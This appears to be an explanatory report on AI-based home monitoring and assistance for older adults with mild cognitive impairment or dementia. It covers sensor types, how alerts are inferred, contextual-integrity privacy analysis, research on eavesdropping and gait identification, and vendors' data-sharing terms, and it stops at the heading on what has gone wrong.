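# Privacy and acceptance of AI monitoring and assistance for older adults with cognitive impairment

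## What are these systems, and whom are they for?

AI monitoring systems for older adults combine sensors in the home or on the body with software that infers what the person is doing. The sensors range from a simple switch on the front door to a radar unit on a bedroom wall. The software may send a text message to a daughter, produce a weekly summary for a nurse, or give a spoken reminder to the person who lives there. Continuous contextual sensing means collecting signals round the clock so that software can infer the situation as well as the act. For example, a person lying still at three in the morning is probably asleep if they are in bed, but may have fallen if they are on the bathroom floor. Most of these systems rely on passive monitoring, which requires no action from the person, so they don't have to remember to press a button.

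Studies of this technology recruit healthy older adults, people with mild cognitive impairment, and people with dementia. Results from one group may not apply to another. For example, the views of a healthy seventy-year-old imagining a bed sensor are not directly comparable with those of a person with dementia who already sleeps on one.

### Mild cognitive impairment, dementia and living alone

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking beyond normal ageing that leaves everyday independence largely intact. A person with MCI may take longer over bills, cooking or medication but still gets them done. About 20% of Americans aged 65 and over have it, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures*. That estimate falls between 17% in a systematic review and 22% in a national survey. *Panoramic view of cognitive impairment*,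 an editorial, summarises a meta-analysis of 233 studies that found MCI in 19.7% of people over 50 worldwide, and in 17.9% of those living in the community.

MCI often does not end in dementia. *Prevalence of cognitive impairment among older adult Palestinians* estimates that between 8% and 15% of people with MCI progress to dementia each year. Others stay as they are or recover. Only about 8% of older Americans with MCI ever receive a diagnosis, so people whose families install a system because of an MCI diagnosis are a small minority of those who have it.

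Dementia is cognitive decline severe enough to interfere with independent daily life. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people worldwide had dementia in 2021, with nearly 10 million new cases a year. In the United States, 7.4 million people aged 65 and over have Alzheimer's dementia, judged by symptoms rather than biological tests.

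Many of these people live alone, though estimates depend on the counting method. *Living alone with dementia* (Clare, Martyr and colleagues, 2025) analysed the general-practice records of 205,507 people with dementia in England and found that 40% of those outside care homes lived alone in 2023. Doctors had noted the living situation of 68% of the people in the records. The team counted the rest as living alone if nobody else at their address had registered with the same practice, which misclassifies people whose partners use a different one. When the team used shared registration for everyone, the figure fell to 17%. *Prevalence of living alone with dementia and other progressive neurological conditions* reports a figure of 33% for Parkinson's disease from the same records.

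American estimates of how many people with dementia live alone vary just as widely. The Alzheimer's Association reports that 65% of people with dementia live in the community and that 26% of those live alone. Applied to the 7.4 million, these shares imply about 1.25 million people. *Bridging the care gap for people living alone with dementia*, which draws on two national surveys, estimates around half a million. The surveys probably differ in whom they count as having dementia. The totals are larger when MCI is included. Leigh (2023), in *Caution*, a news article from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that one in four older Americans with either condition lives alone. A research project at the same university, cited in KFF Health News' *Going It Alone*, estimates that at least 4.3 million people aged 55 or over with some cognitive impairment or dementia live alone. That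 last figure is of little use for estimating how many people need monitoring, because most people with MCI manage day to day.

### Why families and services turn to monitoring

Clare and colleagues reviewed 200 research articles and found that practitioners and relatives worried most often about people with dementia not eating or drinking. They also worried about fire, crime and missed medication. People with dementia who live alone go missing about as often as those who live with others, but they are more likely to die before anyone finds them. Relatives generally support the person's wish to stay at home and accept some risk, until they notice signs such as weight loss, piles of unwashed laundry or unanswered phone calls.

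The pendant alarm, an older device, works only if its wearer remembers what it is for, and researchers found that many people with dementia did not know they had one. A third of carers thought the alarms had no value. The failure of these alarms for people with dementia is the main practical argument for passive monitoring.

Human help is also scarce. The Alzheimer's Association counts 12.7 million unpaid caregivers of people with dementia in the United States, who gave an average of nearly 30 hours of care a week in 2025. Paid home care cost a median of $34 an hour in 2024, and about 79% of home care workers leave their jobs in a year. The country will need about 772,400 more direct care workers between 2024 and 2034. Sensors can do some of the work of checking on people, but they can't cook for them or wash them, so they replace little of this labour.

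### The sensors and what they record

*Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) is a scoping review, which surveys existing research without pooling results. The reviewers screened 1,339 records and kept 48 studies, 22 in private homes, 15 in institutions and 11 in both. The main division in the technology is between wearable sensors, which touch the body, and ambient sensors, which are placed in the room.

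| Sensor | What it records |
|---|---|
| Motion (infrared) | That a warm body moved in a given room, and when |
| Door or contact switch | Opening and closing of outside doors, fridge, microwave |
| Bed, chair or floor pressure | Presence, posture, getting up; some sleep mats also pick up heart and breathing rate |
| Power (smart plug or cable) | When a television, lamp or microwave is in use |
| Vibration | A jolt to one object, such as a pill box or toilet tank |
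| Temperature and humidity | Heat above a stove, steam from a shower |
| Radar | Movement, walking, breathing and heartbeat, in the dark and through clothing |
| Depth sensor or LiDAR (laser ranging) | Distances to surfaces, hence the outline of a body without a recognisable face |
| Camera | Full images, from which software can also estimate gait or pulse |
| Microphone | Speech, footsteps, household sounds |
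| Wearable | Acceleration, heart rate, skin conductance, temperature |
| Location (GPS or radio tag) | Position outdoors, or closeness of a tagged person or object to a reader |

What software can infer from these signals goes well beyond what the right-hand column suggests.

Kadem and colleagues rate wearables as more precise and better suited to early dementia, and ambient sensors as better suited to advanced dementia, when people forget a device or pull it off. However, in one of the 48 studies they include, 17 nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia wore motion sensors on both wrists and both ankles for four weeks, and non-compliance affected only 11% of recordings. Those residents had staff around them, whereas a person living alone has nobody to put a sensor back on.

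The review rates privacy concern as lower for wearables and "variable" for ambient sensors. The "variable" rating covers both a switch on a fridge and a camera in a bedroom, so a family can learn very little from it about a particular device. Unlike a wristband, an ambient sensor also records everyone who enters the room. Of the 48 studies, 29 concern technical development and 19 concern how people used the systems, so the literature is stronger on whether a sensor works than on what it is like to live with one.

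### From raw signal to alert

For *Exploring AI Smart Home Aging-in-Place*, Atluri, Phelps and colleagues (2024) installed a commercial smart home system in 13 American homes of people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Each person took part with a care partner, who was a spouse, partner or adult child.

The process begins with raw signals, which in this system were mostly short, routine events with timestamps. For example, the kitchen motion sensor fires at 7:42, the fridge door opens at 7:43, and the pill box shakes at 7:50. Other sensors produce much more data. A pulse sensor on the wrist may take 25 to 1,000 readings a second.

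Software then turns the signals into activities. For example, it records kitchen movement, an open fridge and a running microwave as "breakfast", and a shaking pill box as "medication taken". Some systems use hand-written rules and others use models trained on examples, but both are guessing at the activity. One household in the study pointed out that an open fridge does not prove that anyone ate, and several wanted the system to tell taking pills from refilling the box. Trained models also do worse on people they were not trained on. One radar system that Kadem and colleagues describe recognised activities with 93% accuracy in people it had trained on and 86% in new users.

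Next comes the personal baseline, a statistical picture of what is normal for this person or this home. Atluri and colleagues installed the sensors at least a month before they introduced the app, so that the software had time to build one. The reason for a personal baseline is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose software measures how unusual a night is by

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is tonight's count of bathroom visits, μ the person's average and σ the usual spread around it. A woman who averages 2 visits with a spread of 0.7 and tonight makes 5 scores about 4.3, far outside her normal range. A man who averages 4 with a spread of 1.5 also makes 5, and scores about 0.7, an ordinary night. A single fixed limit for everybody would either miss her or pester his family.

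Deviation detection compares the new score with a threshold. A low threshold catches more real trouble but raises more false alarms, and the balance depends heavily on how rare the trouble is. Progressive illness adds a problem that no choice of threshold removes. If the software keeps updating the baseline from recent weeks, it treats a slow decline as normal, but if the baseline stays fixed, almost every day eventually counts as a deviation. Long records help with this. Kadem and colleagues describe a single case, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose home sensors ran for 490 days. Most of the patterns matched what a nurse learned in regular interviews, but the sensors also picked up some changes that the nurse had not yet identified.

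As its last step, the system sends an alert or a report to another person, or a prompt to the person at home.

Errors can occur at any step. In the 13 homes, sensors fell off, signals dropped and water got into the toilet-tank device. Three households received alerts about open garage doors that were actually closed, and four received alerts about food left in the microwave when there was none. Once, the software classified a house as empty when the care partner was out and the person with MCI was napping. The system also could not tell occupants apart or distinguish them from pets. Eight of the 13 people with MCI lived full-time with a spouse, so the "personal" baseline in those homes reflected the whole household's activity.

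### Monitoring and adaptive assistance

These systems fall into two groups according to how they respond to what the software infers. Monitoring systems inform someone else, such as a caregiver, while adaptive assistance responds to the person directly with reminders, prompts or conversation. *Assistive Intelligence* (Mohapatra and Ghaiumy Anaraky, 2026), a concept paper on AI across the stages of dementia, gives the example of a man who goes to the kitchen every morning. When he does not appear one day, the system either reminds him that it is time for breakfast or alerts a caregiver to check on him.

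The same sensors and inference can trigger an alert to his daughter or a reminder to him, but the two affect him differently. With an alert, his daughter learns that he is still in bed. With a reminder, no information has to leave the house, but a voice tells him what to do. Some devices do both. A smart pill dispenser may remind him twice, a short interval apart, and notify a relative only if he still has not taken the dose.

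Monitoring was much more common than assistance in the 13 homes. Eleven households used the app to monitor doors. Every care partner could use it, but only five of the people with MCI had the app or its text notifications. Three of those five found it useful for medication, one because they could get reminders in the garden. Six households said the monitoring was more than the person's condition required, and four care partners who spent most of the day with the person found the information redundant. Much of the demand for monitoring at the MCI stage therefore came from worry about what might happen later, or from care partners who lived elsewhere.

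### The parties

The sensors record the older adult, who is usually also the intended beneficiary. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, observe that older adults are often not the main users of the interface. The main user is commonly a family caregiver, an unpaid relative or friend who, in private homes, often also sets up and fixes the equipment. Paid carers want few, clear alerts that fit into a shift. Clinicians may want detailed data, while the older adult may want strict limits on what anyone keeps.

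The vendor and the payer are also involved, though they are easier to overlook. The vendor sells the system and often runs the software on its own servers, in which case it receives the data before any relative does. The payer may be the family, an insurer or a public programme. In the United States, Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, paid 44% of long-term care spending in 2021. Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65, paid 20%, and patients and families paid 14% out of pocket. Payers have a financial interest in whether someone can stay out of a nursing home, where a private room cost an average of $127,750 a year in 2024.

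Some people with dementia have no family caregiver. In a British cohort that Clare and colleagues cite, 18% of people with dementia who lived alone had little or no informal support. A German study found that 6.9% of those living alone had nobody to count on in an emergency, and that for another 9.3% nobody could come within 24 hours. Monitoring depends on having someone who can act on the information, and the people at greatest risk are the least likely to have such a person.

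### Three kinds of privacy

People who object to a sensor on privacy grounds may have different kinds of privacy in mind. Physical privacy is freedom from being seen, heard or intruded on in one's body and home, so a camera in the bathroom violates it even if nobody watches the footage. Informational privacy is control over who gets data about oneself and what they do with it. Decisional privacy is the freedom to make one's own choices without interference, including refusing a device or switching it off for an afternoon.

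A system can intrude on one kind of privacy (physical, informational or decisional) without intruding on the others. A pressure mat under a mattress hardly intrudes on the body, yet it can send a stranger a nightly record of someone's sleep. A talking reminder that stores and transmits nothing doesn't affect informational privacy, but it intrudes on decisional privacy if it repeats "time for your shower" until the person gives in. Replacing a camera with a motion sensor addresses the physical objection but may leave informational and decisional privacy unchanged.

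### Contextual integrity

Informational privacy is the hardest of the three to judge, because people often share intimate facts without feeling wronged. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain when sharing violates privacy. In her theory, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting. She describes each flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, which she calls the "transmission principle".

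Take a widower with MCI whose motion sensor counts his night-time trips to the bathroom. The count could go to three places.

| Parameter | Nurse | Daughter | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Monitoring vendor | Monitoring vendor | Monitoring vendor |
| Subject | The widower | The widower | The widower |
| Information type | Bathroom visits per night | Bathroom visits per night | Bathroom visits per night |
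| Recipient | Community nurse | His daughter | His insurer |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence, for his treatment | He agreed and can stop it | A clause in the contract he signed |

Only the last two rows differ, and they determine whether the flow of information is appropriate. Patients tell nurses about their bladders, and nurses keep it to themselves and use it to help, for instance by checking for an infection, so the flow to the nurse fits an old norm. The insurer receives the same number but could use it to set a price or contest a claim. The man's relationship with his insurer does not entitle it to a nightly log of his bathroom use, and his signature on a long contract does not make the flow appropriate. A theory that classified the bathroom count only as sensitive or not sensitive would have to judge both flows the same way.

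Sending the count to the daughter is the difficult case. If only the condition of transfer changes, so that the vendor's default settings send it to her without her father's agreement, a caring arrangement starts to look like spying. Even if he agrees, the norm is unsettled, because families differ on how much a grown child should know about a parent's body, and until recently no child could have known this. Critics of contextual integrity point to such cases because a theory that appeals to existing norms has trouble where there are none yet. Nissenbaum replies that we should ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes and values of its setting better than the arrangement it replaces. Here the old arrangement was a phone call in which the daughter asked how he had slept and he told her as much as he liked.

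## What can sensors reveal about the person at home?

A sensor log reveals private things that a father would not mention to his daughter on the phone, such as how often he got up in the night, and some he does not know, such as whether he crosses the hall more slowly than he did last spring. A single reading, such as movement in the bathroom at 3:12, shows hardly any of this. Software, or a person reading the log, can infer it by combining that reading with the time of night, the other sensors and the previous few months of data.

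### How a signal becomes an intimate fact

Researchers have tested some of the inferences below, particularly those about sleep and cognitive decline. The rows on sexual activity and alcohol are based only on reasoning from what the sensors record, so no error rate can be given for them.

| Fact | Signals | Inference step | What else leaves the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Bed mat or radar | Long stillness with slow, regular breathing counts as sleep | Lying awake |
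| Toileting | Bed exit, bathroom motion, jolt to the toilet tank | Count short visits and compare with the person's average | Fetching a glass of water |
| Bathing | Humidity and bathroom motion | Steam while somebody is present means a shower; then count the days between showers | Laundry drying (and a wash at the sink leaves no steam) |
| Illness | Bathroom visits, breathing rate, time in bed | Several measures leave their usual range in the same few days | A heatwave, new tablets |
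| Visitors | Front door, motion in two rooms | One person cannot be in two rooms at once | A dog |
| Sexual activity | Bed mat or radar that registers two bodies, or a microphone | Movement with faster heart and breathing rates in both people | A coughing fit, a bad dream |
| Drinking alcohol | Jolts to a drinks cabinet, heart rate overnight | Link evening openings to a raised pulse and broken sleep | Biscuits in the same cabinet, a fever |
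| Cognitive decline | Walking speed, pill-box openings, bed exits | Compare months of routine with the person's past, or with people who have a diagnosis | Arthritis, grief |

Data from a cheap motion sensor makes it easy to infer when someone uses the toilet. Detecting sexual activity takes a more precise sensor, but families do put such sensors in bedrooms to watch for falls or breathing trouble, and the data can reveal sexual activity even if nobody meant to collect that information. Radio sensing is the clearest example of one device revealing many things. *Quantifying Itch and its Impact on Sleep* (2025) applies machine learning to radio signals to measure itching at night. Earlier work that it cites used radio signals to estimate sleep stages, walking speed, stride length, and the posture of a person on the other side of a wall.

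Families and doctors most want sensors to reveal illness. Delirium is sudden confusion, often brought on by an infection, and is hard to spot in someone who already has dementia. Doctors diagnose it in person, using criteria they rarely apply outside hospitals. In *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched an open dataset of sensor records from the homes of people with dementia for patterns consistent with delirium. They call the work a proof of concept, and a doctor still has to confirm whether such a pattern is delirium.

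The same signal can also point to different conditions. More bathroom visits may mean an infection, but the review *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* describes a study in which people with MCI used the bathroom and kitchen more than the comparison group. A family that installs a sensor to catch infections is therefore also collecting evidence about memory.

### One invented night

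Ruth and her sensor log are invented examples. She is 81, has mild cognitive impairment and lives alone in a ground-floor flat. The flat has a motion sensor in every room, a contact switch on the front door, a pressure mat under the mattress and a smart plug on the kettle.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:40 | Bed occupied |
| 00:55 | Bed empty, bathroom motion; bed occupied again at 01:03 |
| 02:10 | Bed empty, bathroom motion; bed occupied again at 02:18 |
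| 03:30 | Bed empty, bathroom motion, then kitchen motion |
| 03:44 | Kettle draws power for three minutes |
| 04:05 | Front door opens and closes; no motion in any room afterwards |
| 04:31 | Front door opens and closes; hall motion |
| 04:50 | Bed occupied until 09:40 |
| 10:00 | Front door opens; motion in kitchen and bedroom at the same time |
| 10:42 | Front door opens and closes; motion in one room at a time |

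Motion sensors register movement, so an empty flat and a woman sitting still leave the same record. Ruth's son would probably conclude from the log that she got up three times and then wandered outside in the dark for 26 minutes, and he might start looking at care homes. But she may have let her cat out, sat by the window with her tea, and let it in again. He could ask her, but someone with MCI may not remember, and then the log is likely to count for more than her account.

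A clinician would first want to see the log from previous weeks. If Ruth normally gets up once a night, three bathroom visits and a late morning could be explained by a urinary infection, a water tablet taken too late in the day, diabetes, or an ordinary bad night. If she did go out, delirium is also possible. The log can't confirm any of these, but together they are a good reason for a urine test and a review of her medicines.

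A burglar could use this log without any medical knowledge. Nobody else moved in the flat overnight, so Ruth probably lives alone. She slept heavily until 09:40, and one visitor came at ten and left before 10:45. From a week of such logs, he could learn the visitor's timetable and Ruth's regular outings. He could also misread what happened at 04:05, as her son did, and enter while she is home.

### Finding cognitive decline in household data

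In a small 2008 study, Hayes and colleagues tested whether sensors in an ordinary home could detect signs of mild cognitive impairment (MCI). They fitted the homes of 14 older people who lived alone with infrared sensors in each room and contact switches on the doors, and recorded for at least six months. Walking speed and day-to-day activity varied more in the people with MCI than in the healthy ones, according to the review *Nonwearable Sensor-Based In-Home Assessment of Subtle Daily Behavioral Changes*.

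Motion sensors can measure walking speed because they sit at known distances. If two of them are three metres apart and fire four seconds apart, the person walked at 0.75 metres a second. Researchers then express the variability as a coefficient of variation,

CV = σ / μ,

where μ and σ are again the person's average and spread, this time of walking speed. Someone who averages 0.8 metres a second with a spread of 0.08 has a CV of 0.1. Someone with the same average and a spread of 0.16 has a CV of 0.2, and would look identical to the first person in a single timed walk at a clinic.

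Dodge and colleagues (2012), in *In-home walking speeds and variability trajectories associated with mild cognitive impairment*, used a line of ceiling sensors to track walking in a larger group, 54 people with intact cognition and 39 with MCI. People with non-amnestic MCI, which mainly affects abilities other than memory, walked more slowly. They were also overrepresented among both the most variable and the least variable walkers, so software that looked only for erratic walking would miss some of them.

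*Wearable Sensor Technologies and Gait Analysis for Early Detection of Dementia*, a review from December 2025, reports that people with MCI have a maximal walking speed 0.25 to 0.35 metres a second lower than healthy controls. That is a large gap, but few people walk at maximal speed at home.

Medication habits can carry information about cognition too. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* (Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed 64 cognitively healthy older adults for about two years. Those who later developed MCI had tended to open their pill boxes later in the day and at less regular times, so a device sold to help with medication had detected a difference before the diagnosis.

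*Passive digital health technologies for Alzheimer's disease screening and diagnosis* (Matias, Prociów and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of how well such inference works. It covers 30 studies published between 2014 and July 2024, with a median of 87 participants and a range from 12 to 82,829. Seventeen aimed to tell healthy people from those with MCI. Most used wearables, mainly on the wrist, and only a few used radar, bed sensors or a smart home. Three used microphones. Speech matters even if no software analyses the words, since one correlation in the review links more conversation time to higher glucose use in the brain, which Alzheimer's disease tends to reduce.

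Across the nineteen studies that sorted people into groups, median sensitivity (the share of impaired people correctly flagged) and median specificity (the share of unimpaired people correctly cleared) were both between 80% and 90%. Median AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random impaired person above a random healthy one, was about 78%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These numbers are probably too high for homes outside the studies. They all came from cross-validation, in which a team trains a model on part of its sample and tests it on the rest, so the model is never tested on people from another city or with another brand of sensor. The most common recording period was one week, and 12 of the 30 studies collected their data in a laboratory. Only one study made its data public.

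Even taken at face value, the figures produce many false alarms. Suppose software with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity screens 1,000 people over 65, and that 200 of them have MCI, in line with the American estimate. It flags 170 of those 200. It also flags 15% of the other 800, which is 120 people. The chance that a flagged person has MCI is then

170 / (170 + 120) ≈ 0.59,

so about four in ten of the people it flags do not have the condition. As a reason to offer somebody a memory test, that is respectable. As a statement to a family about their mother, it is poor.

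Moon and colleagues are gathering better evidence in Singapore. They are recruiting 200 people with normal cognition or MCI, monitoring them at home with motion, door, bed and pill-box sensors, and giving them cognitive tests every year for comparison. They had enrolled 138 by June 2025 but had not begun the full analysis. The study excludes people with dementia and withdraws anyone who develops it. That is sensible for research on early detection, but a model trained on these data can't show how dementia itself progresses.

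### A diagnosis nobody asked for

A woman who goes to a doctor because she worries about her memory has decided that she wants to know. She chooses when to go, and she can bring her husband or cancel. The doctor looks for other causes, such as depression or medication side effects, and explains what the result does and doesn't mean for the future. Afterwards she decides whom to tell.

A diagnosis inferred from sensor data skips most of the steps in a clinical assessment. For example, a family might buy a motion sensor because of falls, and some months later a software update might add a "cognitive health" score. The daughter may see the score on her phone before her mother hears of it, and nobody will have ruled out other causes, such as arthritis or grief. The mother has no appointment to decline, and the software can repeat the test every month. Because mild cognitive impairment (MCI) so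 often goes undiagnosed, an accurate system would mostly flag people whom no doctor has diagnosed. Even a correct flag can frighten people more than it should if they think MCI always leads to dementia.

Matias and colleagues treat passive sensing as a way to identify people who may need a proper assessment, and leave formal diagnosis to clinicians. They also present the argument for early detection, which is that it gives people time to state their wishes for care and put their finances in order. That argument is a good one, and some older people accept it. Hackett, Wurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Views of Smartphone-Based Monitoring for Dementia Risk*, interviewed 17 cognitively normal older adults, who were interested in early detection but uneasy about being monitored. Some also raised confounding, which is the weak point of the whole method. But the participants were already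 involved with an Alzheimer's research centre and were considering a study they could decline. Their interest therefore supports offering detection to people who want it rather than adding it to a fall sensor.

A score without an explanation is also hard to dispute. Takahashi, Cook and Schmitter-Edgecombe, in *Room-Aware Behavioral Profiling for Cognitive Health Monitoring in Smart Homes*, name unexplained "black box" predictions as one of two barriers to using smart homes as an early warning system, along with patchy sensor data. The system in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Home Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection* therefore ties each prediction to aspects of daily life, grouped into physical activity, daily tasks, cognitive engagement and sleep. If the explanation is irregular bedtimes, the person can at least offer another cause, such as late calls from a sister in Australia.

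If someone already has a dementia diagnosis, others may infer decline or a new illness from the sensor data. This is less of a shock, but other people may act on it more quickly, for instance by deciding that living at home is no longer safe.

### Listening from next door

An outsider without access to the sensor log can still learn a good deal from wireless traffic. Encryption scrambles the contents of a message but leaves its timing, its size and usually the sender's hardware address visible. If a door switch transmits only when the door opens, each transmission reveals that the door has opened. Drawing conclusions from such patterns is called traffic analysis. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) lists experiments in which researchers inferred users' activities from unencrypted message headers, in laboratories with 19 and 23 devices.

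In laboratory studies, attackers usually own copies of the target devices and train their models on them. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues, 2026) asked what a curious neighbour with ordinary computing skills could learn. With the residents' consent, the researchers recorded the network traffic of a five-room flat for three weeks, without decrypting any of it. They used three Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers), free software and simple scripts.

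The team identified the makers of most devices from hardware addresses, and sometimes the exact model from Bluetooth broadcasts. When residents installed new devices, the companion apps sent the household's Wi-Fi password in plain text. By comparing signal strength at the three computers, the team correctly worked out the direction of four of six stationary devices, which was enough to divide the flat into two or three zones and follow the resident's phone between them. Bursts of laptop, phone and television traffic showed when the resident woke, worked, relaxed and slept. An earlier thesis from the same project, *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), notes that knowing the exact model of a device helps an intruder look up its security flaws.

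The method failed on the devices that matter most for care. Traffic volume revealed whether the television was on, but not the state of the smart bulb or of the motion and humidity sensors, which send regular background messages whether or not anyone is home. Roszeitis and colleagues point out that more skilled attackers have inferred the state of such devices from detailed patterns in their messages. The phone was the most revealing device, so an older person who rarely carries one would have been harder to track. The method was also tested in only one flat, with the computers in its living room, behind an interior wall. Thicker walls between flats would weaken the signal.

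### Recognising a person by their walk

Wi-Fi can also identify people who carry no device. Modern routers aim their signal at each phone or laptop, using regular reports from the device on how the signal is arriving. A person walking through the room disturbs the signal in a way that depends on how they move, and the disturbance appears in these reports. The reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range can record them without the network password.

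Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, recorded 197 people walking through such a signal and obtained usable data from 161. They trained a neural network on 80% of each person's normal walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the walker correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. The network still worked reliably when people walked fast or carried a crate of bottles, and when the receiving device stood in the next room. To check that it had not merely learned the conditions of each session, they gave it recordings of the empty room made just before participants came in. It matched those to the right people about 2% of the time.

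The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The participants came from a student panel, averaged 23 years old, and were asked not to wear skirts, heels or baggy clothes. Each took part for no more than an hour, so the experiment could not show whether a walk remains recognisable months later. The network could identify only people it had been trained on. When it was trained on reports from one position and tested on reports from the others, accuracy fell below 5%. The only exception was a pair of receivers placed close together, where accuracy was just over 25% in one direction. Moving a laptop to another table might therefore prevent identification for a while.

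Results from a sample of students do not show how well gait recognition would work for older people. The variable gait that goes with MCI might make a person harder to identify, and a walking frame or a limp might make it easier. If gait recognition does work in older people's homes, it would solve a real problem, because the commercial system that Atluri and colleagues tested could not tell a husband from a wife. It would do so by linking every movement to a named person, and it could also learn to recognize visitors by their walk.

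### Visitors and paid carers

Roszeitis and colleagues monitored a flat where the residents had bought the devices, but the data also contained signs of when two overnight guests slept. The guests' phones appeared on the network at nine and ten in the evening, and traffic from both dropped off between half past one and two. One phone became active at four in the morning, and the team concluded that its owner had woken. The guests left at about a quarter to twelve.

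*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) explains that Amazon's Alexa by default saves each request to the owner's account, along with any background noise and whatever people said after the device switched on by accident. Anyone with the account password can listen to these recordings. If the device switches on while a visiting neighbour is describing her own diagnosis, her friend's grandson could play the recording if he has the password.

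Sensors can reveal more about paid carers than about guests because carers come every day. Over a month, the sensor on Ruth's front door would record when her carer arrived and left, and the motion sensors would roughly show which rooms the carer worked in. Ruth's family could use these records to find out that nobody came on Tuesday, which they have good reason to want to know. They could also use them to complain that a visit lasted 42 minutes when they had paid for an hour, although Ruth may have sent the carer home early. A guest who dislikes the sensors can suggest meeting in a café, but a carer who objects may lose the client.

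Other people's movements also make inferences about the older adult less reliable. In a shared home, a wife's insomnia can be mistaken for a sign of her husband's cognitive impairment. *Current State of Non-wearable Sensor Technologies for Monitoring Activity Patterns* describes a study that followed 79 healthy people and 18 with MCI for over three years and discarded days with unusual activity, in part because a participant might have had visitors. A system that sends alerts the same night cannot wait to filter out such days. Many studies avoided this problem by recruiting only people who live alone. Muurling and colleagues instead compared one-person and two-person homes, with and without MCI, and *Deep learning for early detection of mild cognitive impairment* (2025) set out to classify 137 participants across homes that included several residents.

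## Who receives the data, and what does the law allow?

The company that runs a bed sensor receives data every night on when the person sleeps, and its suppliers, a care agency and the person's children may receive it too. Remote monitoring is becoming more common. Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home* cites a 2025 report by AARP, the American organisation for older people, and the National Alliance for Caregiving, in which 25% of caregivers used remote monitoring, up from 13% in 2020. That figure includes apps and video calls as well as sensors.

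### Where the data goes

Four products illustrate the main ways data leaves the home. Sensi.AI leases a plug-in device that listens for unusual sounds to home-care agencies. CarePredict sells a wristband to care homes, agencies and families. Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a tabletop robot that talks with older people who spend most of the day alone. Taking Care runs alarms and home sensors in the United Kingdom under the name of the charity Age UK.

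The older adult often does not sign the agreement with the provider. Under *Sensi.Ai’s Terms and Conditions* (2026), the customer is the care agency, which is solely responsible for obtaining every consent the law requires from its clients and staff. Taking Care's *Age UK Trading Personal Alarms Privacy Policy* distinguishes the "User", who lives with the device, from the "Customer", who pays for it. The Customer is typically also a "nominated contact", someone living nearby whom the company calls in an emergency.

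The vendor receives the data first. CarePredict's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists motion, location, heart rate, humidity and light among the wristband's readings. The company uses these to work out when the wearer eats, bathes and cooks, and how long they spend with particular carers or neighbours. It also trains its AI models on the data after removing identifying details.

Sensi.AI's right to reuse recordings from clients' homes is less clear. Its terms give it a perpetual licence to use de-identified recordings and transcripts to improve its services and develop new products. The company also sells an AI agent that makes sales calls, and the clause seems to have been written for those calls. But the licensed material includes information "resulting from the use of the Services", and the services include home monitoring, so the licence may cover home recordings too. An agency should get a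 written commitment from Sensi.AI before promising a client that nobody will reuse her conversations at home.

CarePredict names 19 subcontractors. Amazon Web Services and ClickHouse store data, and four others deliver parcels and presumably need only an address. The company says outside firms may also label data, but it doesn't name any that do. Labelling usually means that a person looks at the records and marks what they show, so this is the subcontractor a family would most want to know about. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) allows some suppliers to use personal information for their own internal purposes, under their own privacy policies.

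Home-care agencies receive information about both their clients and their staff. Sensi.AI offers agencies a sample notice to warn carers that the device may record nearby conversations "regardless of the conversation's nature". The company tells installers to keep the device out of bedrooms and bathrooms. Hospitals run similar programmes, and the American health system Ochsner collects data on "monitored household residents" as well as the person enrolled.

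Relatives see some of the data on their phones. Depending on the subscription, Taking Care tells nominated contacts about movements around the home, departures and returns, and changes in daily routine. On the ElliQ question-and-answer page, the company promises to share information with relatives or a caregiver only if the user explicitly tells the robot to do so. Its privacy policy is looser, allowing it to give health information without prior authorisation to a relative whom the user has named as a contact, if the information is relevant to that relative's part in the care. Few users are likely to compare the two pages. In the smart-speaker study by Cuadra and colleagues, the five older participants did not know who could access their data and had trouble telling the speaker's own functions from other companies' apps.

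Insurers and public payers are newer recipients of this data. Intuition Robotics may, with the user's permission, ask an insurer whether it will pay for a service. The company has also told The Robot Report that its robot ElliQ can use ordinary conversation to score a person's ability to manage tasks such as shopping, and can share the score with Medicaid or long-term care providers. Such a score could help someone qualify for more home care, but it could also count against someone who likes to tell the robot how well they are coping.

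All the vendors may disclose data to the authorities. Intuition Robotics may give information to law enforcement, with or without telling the user, if it believes in good faith that disclosure is appropriate in an investigation of suspected wrongdoing. CarePredict may do so to prevent or address illegal activity, and Taking Care names the coroner's court and social services as possible recipients. Families would welcome disclosure if a parent with dementia went missing, but the same clauses would also let police use the data to track a carer's movements in a client's home.

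CarePredict may also transfer user content in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. It will announce the transfer on its website or in the service, where a wearer with dementia is unlikely to see it. Companies can keep data after a subscription ends. Taking Care typically keeps information for seven years. Intuition Robotics keeps it for at least six years after the user stops using the service, but commits to deleting the data of anyone who withdraws consent, subject to legal exceptions. CarePredict specifies only a "commercially reasonable time".

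### What has already gone wrong

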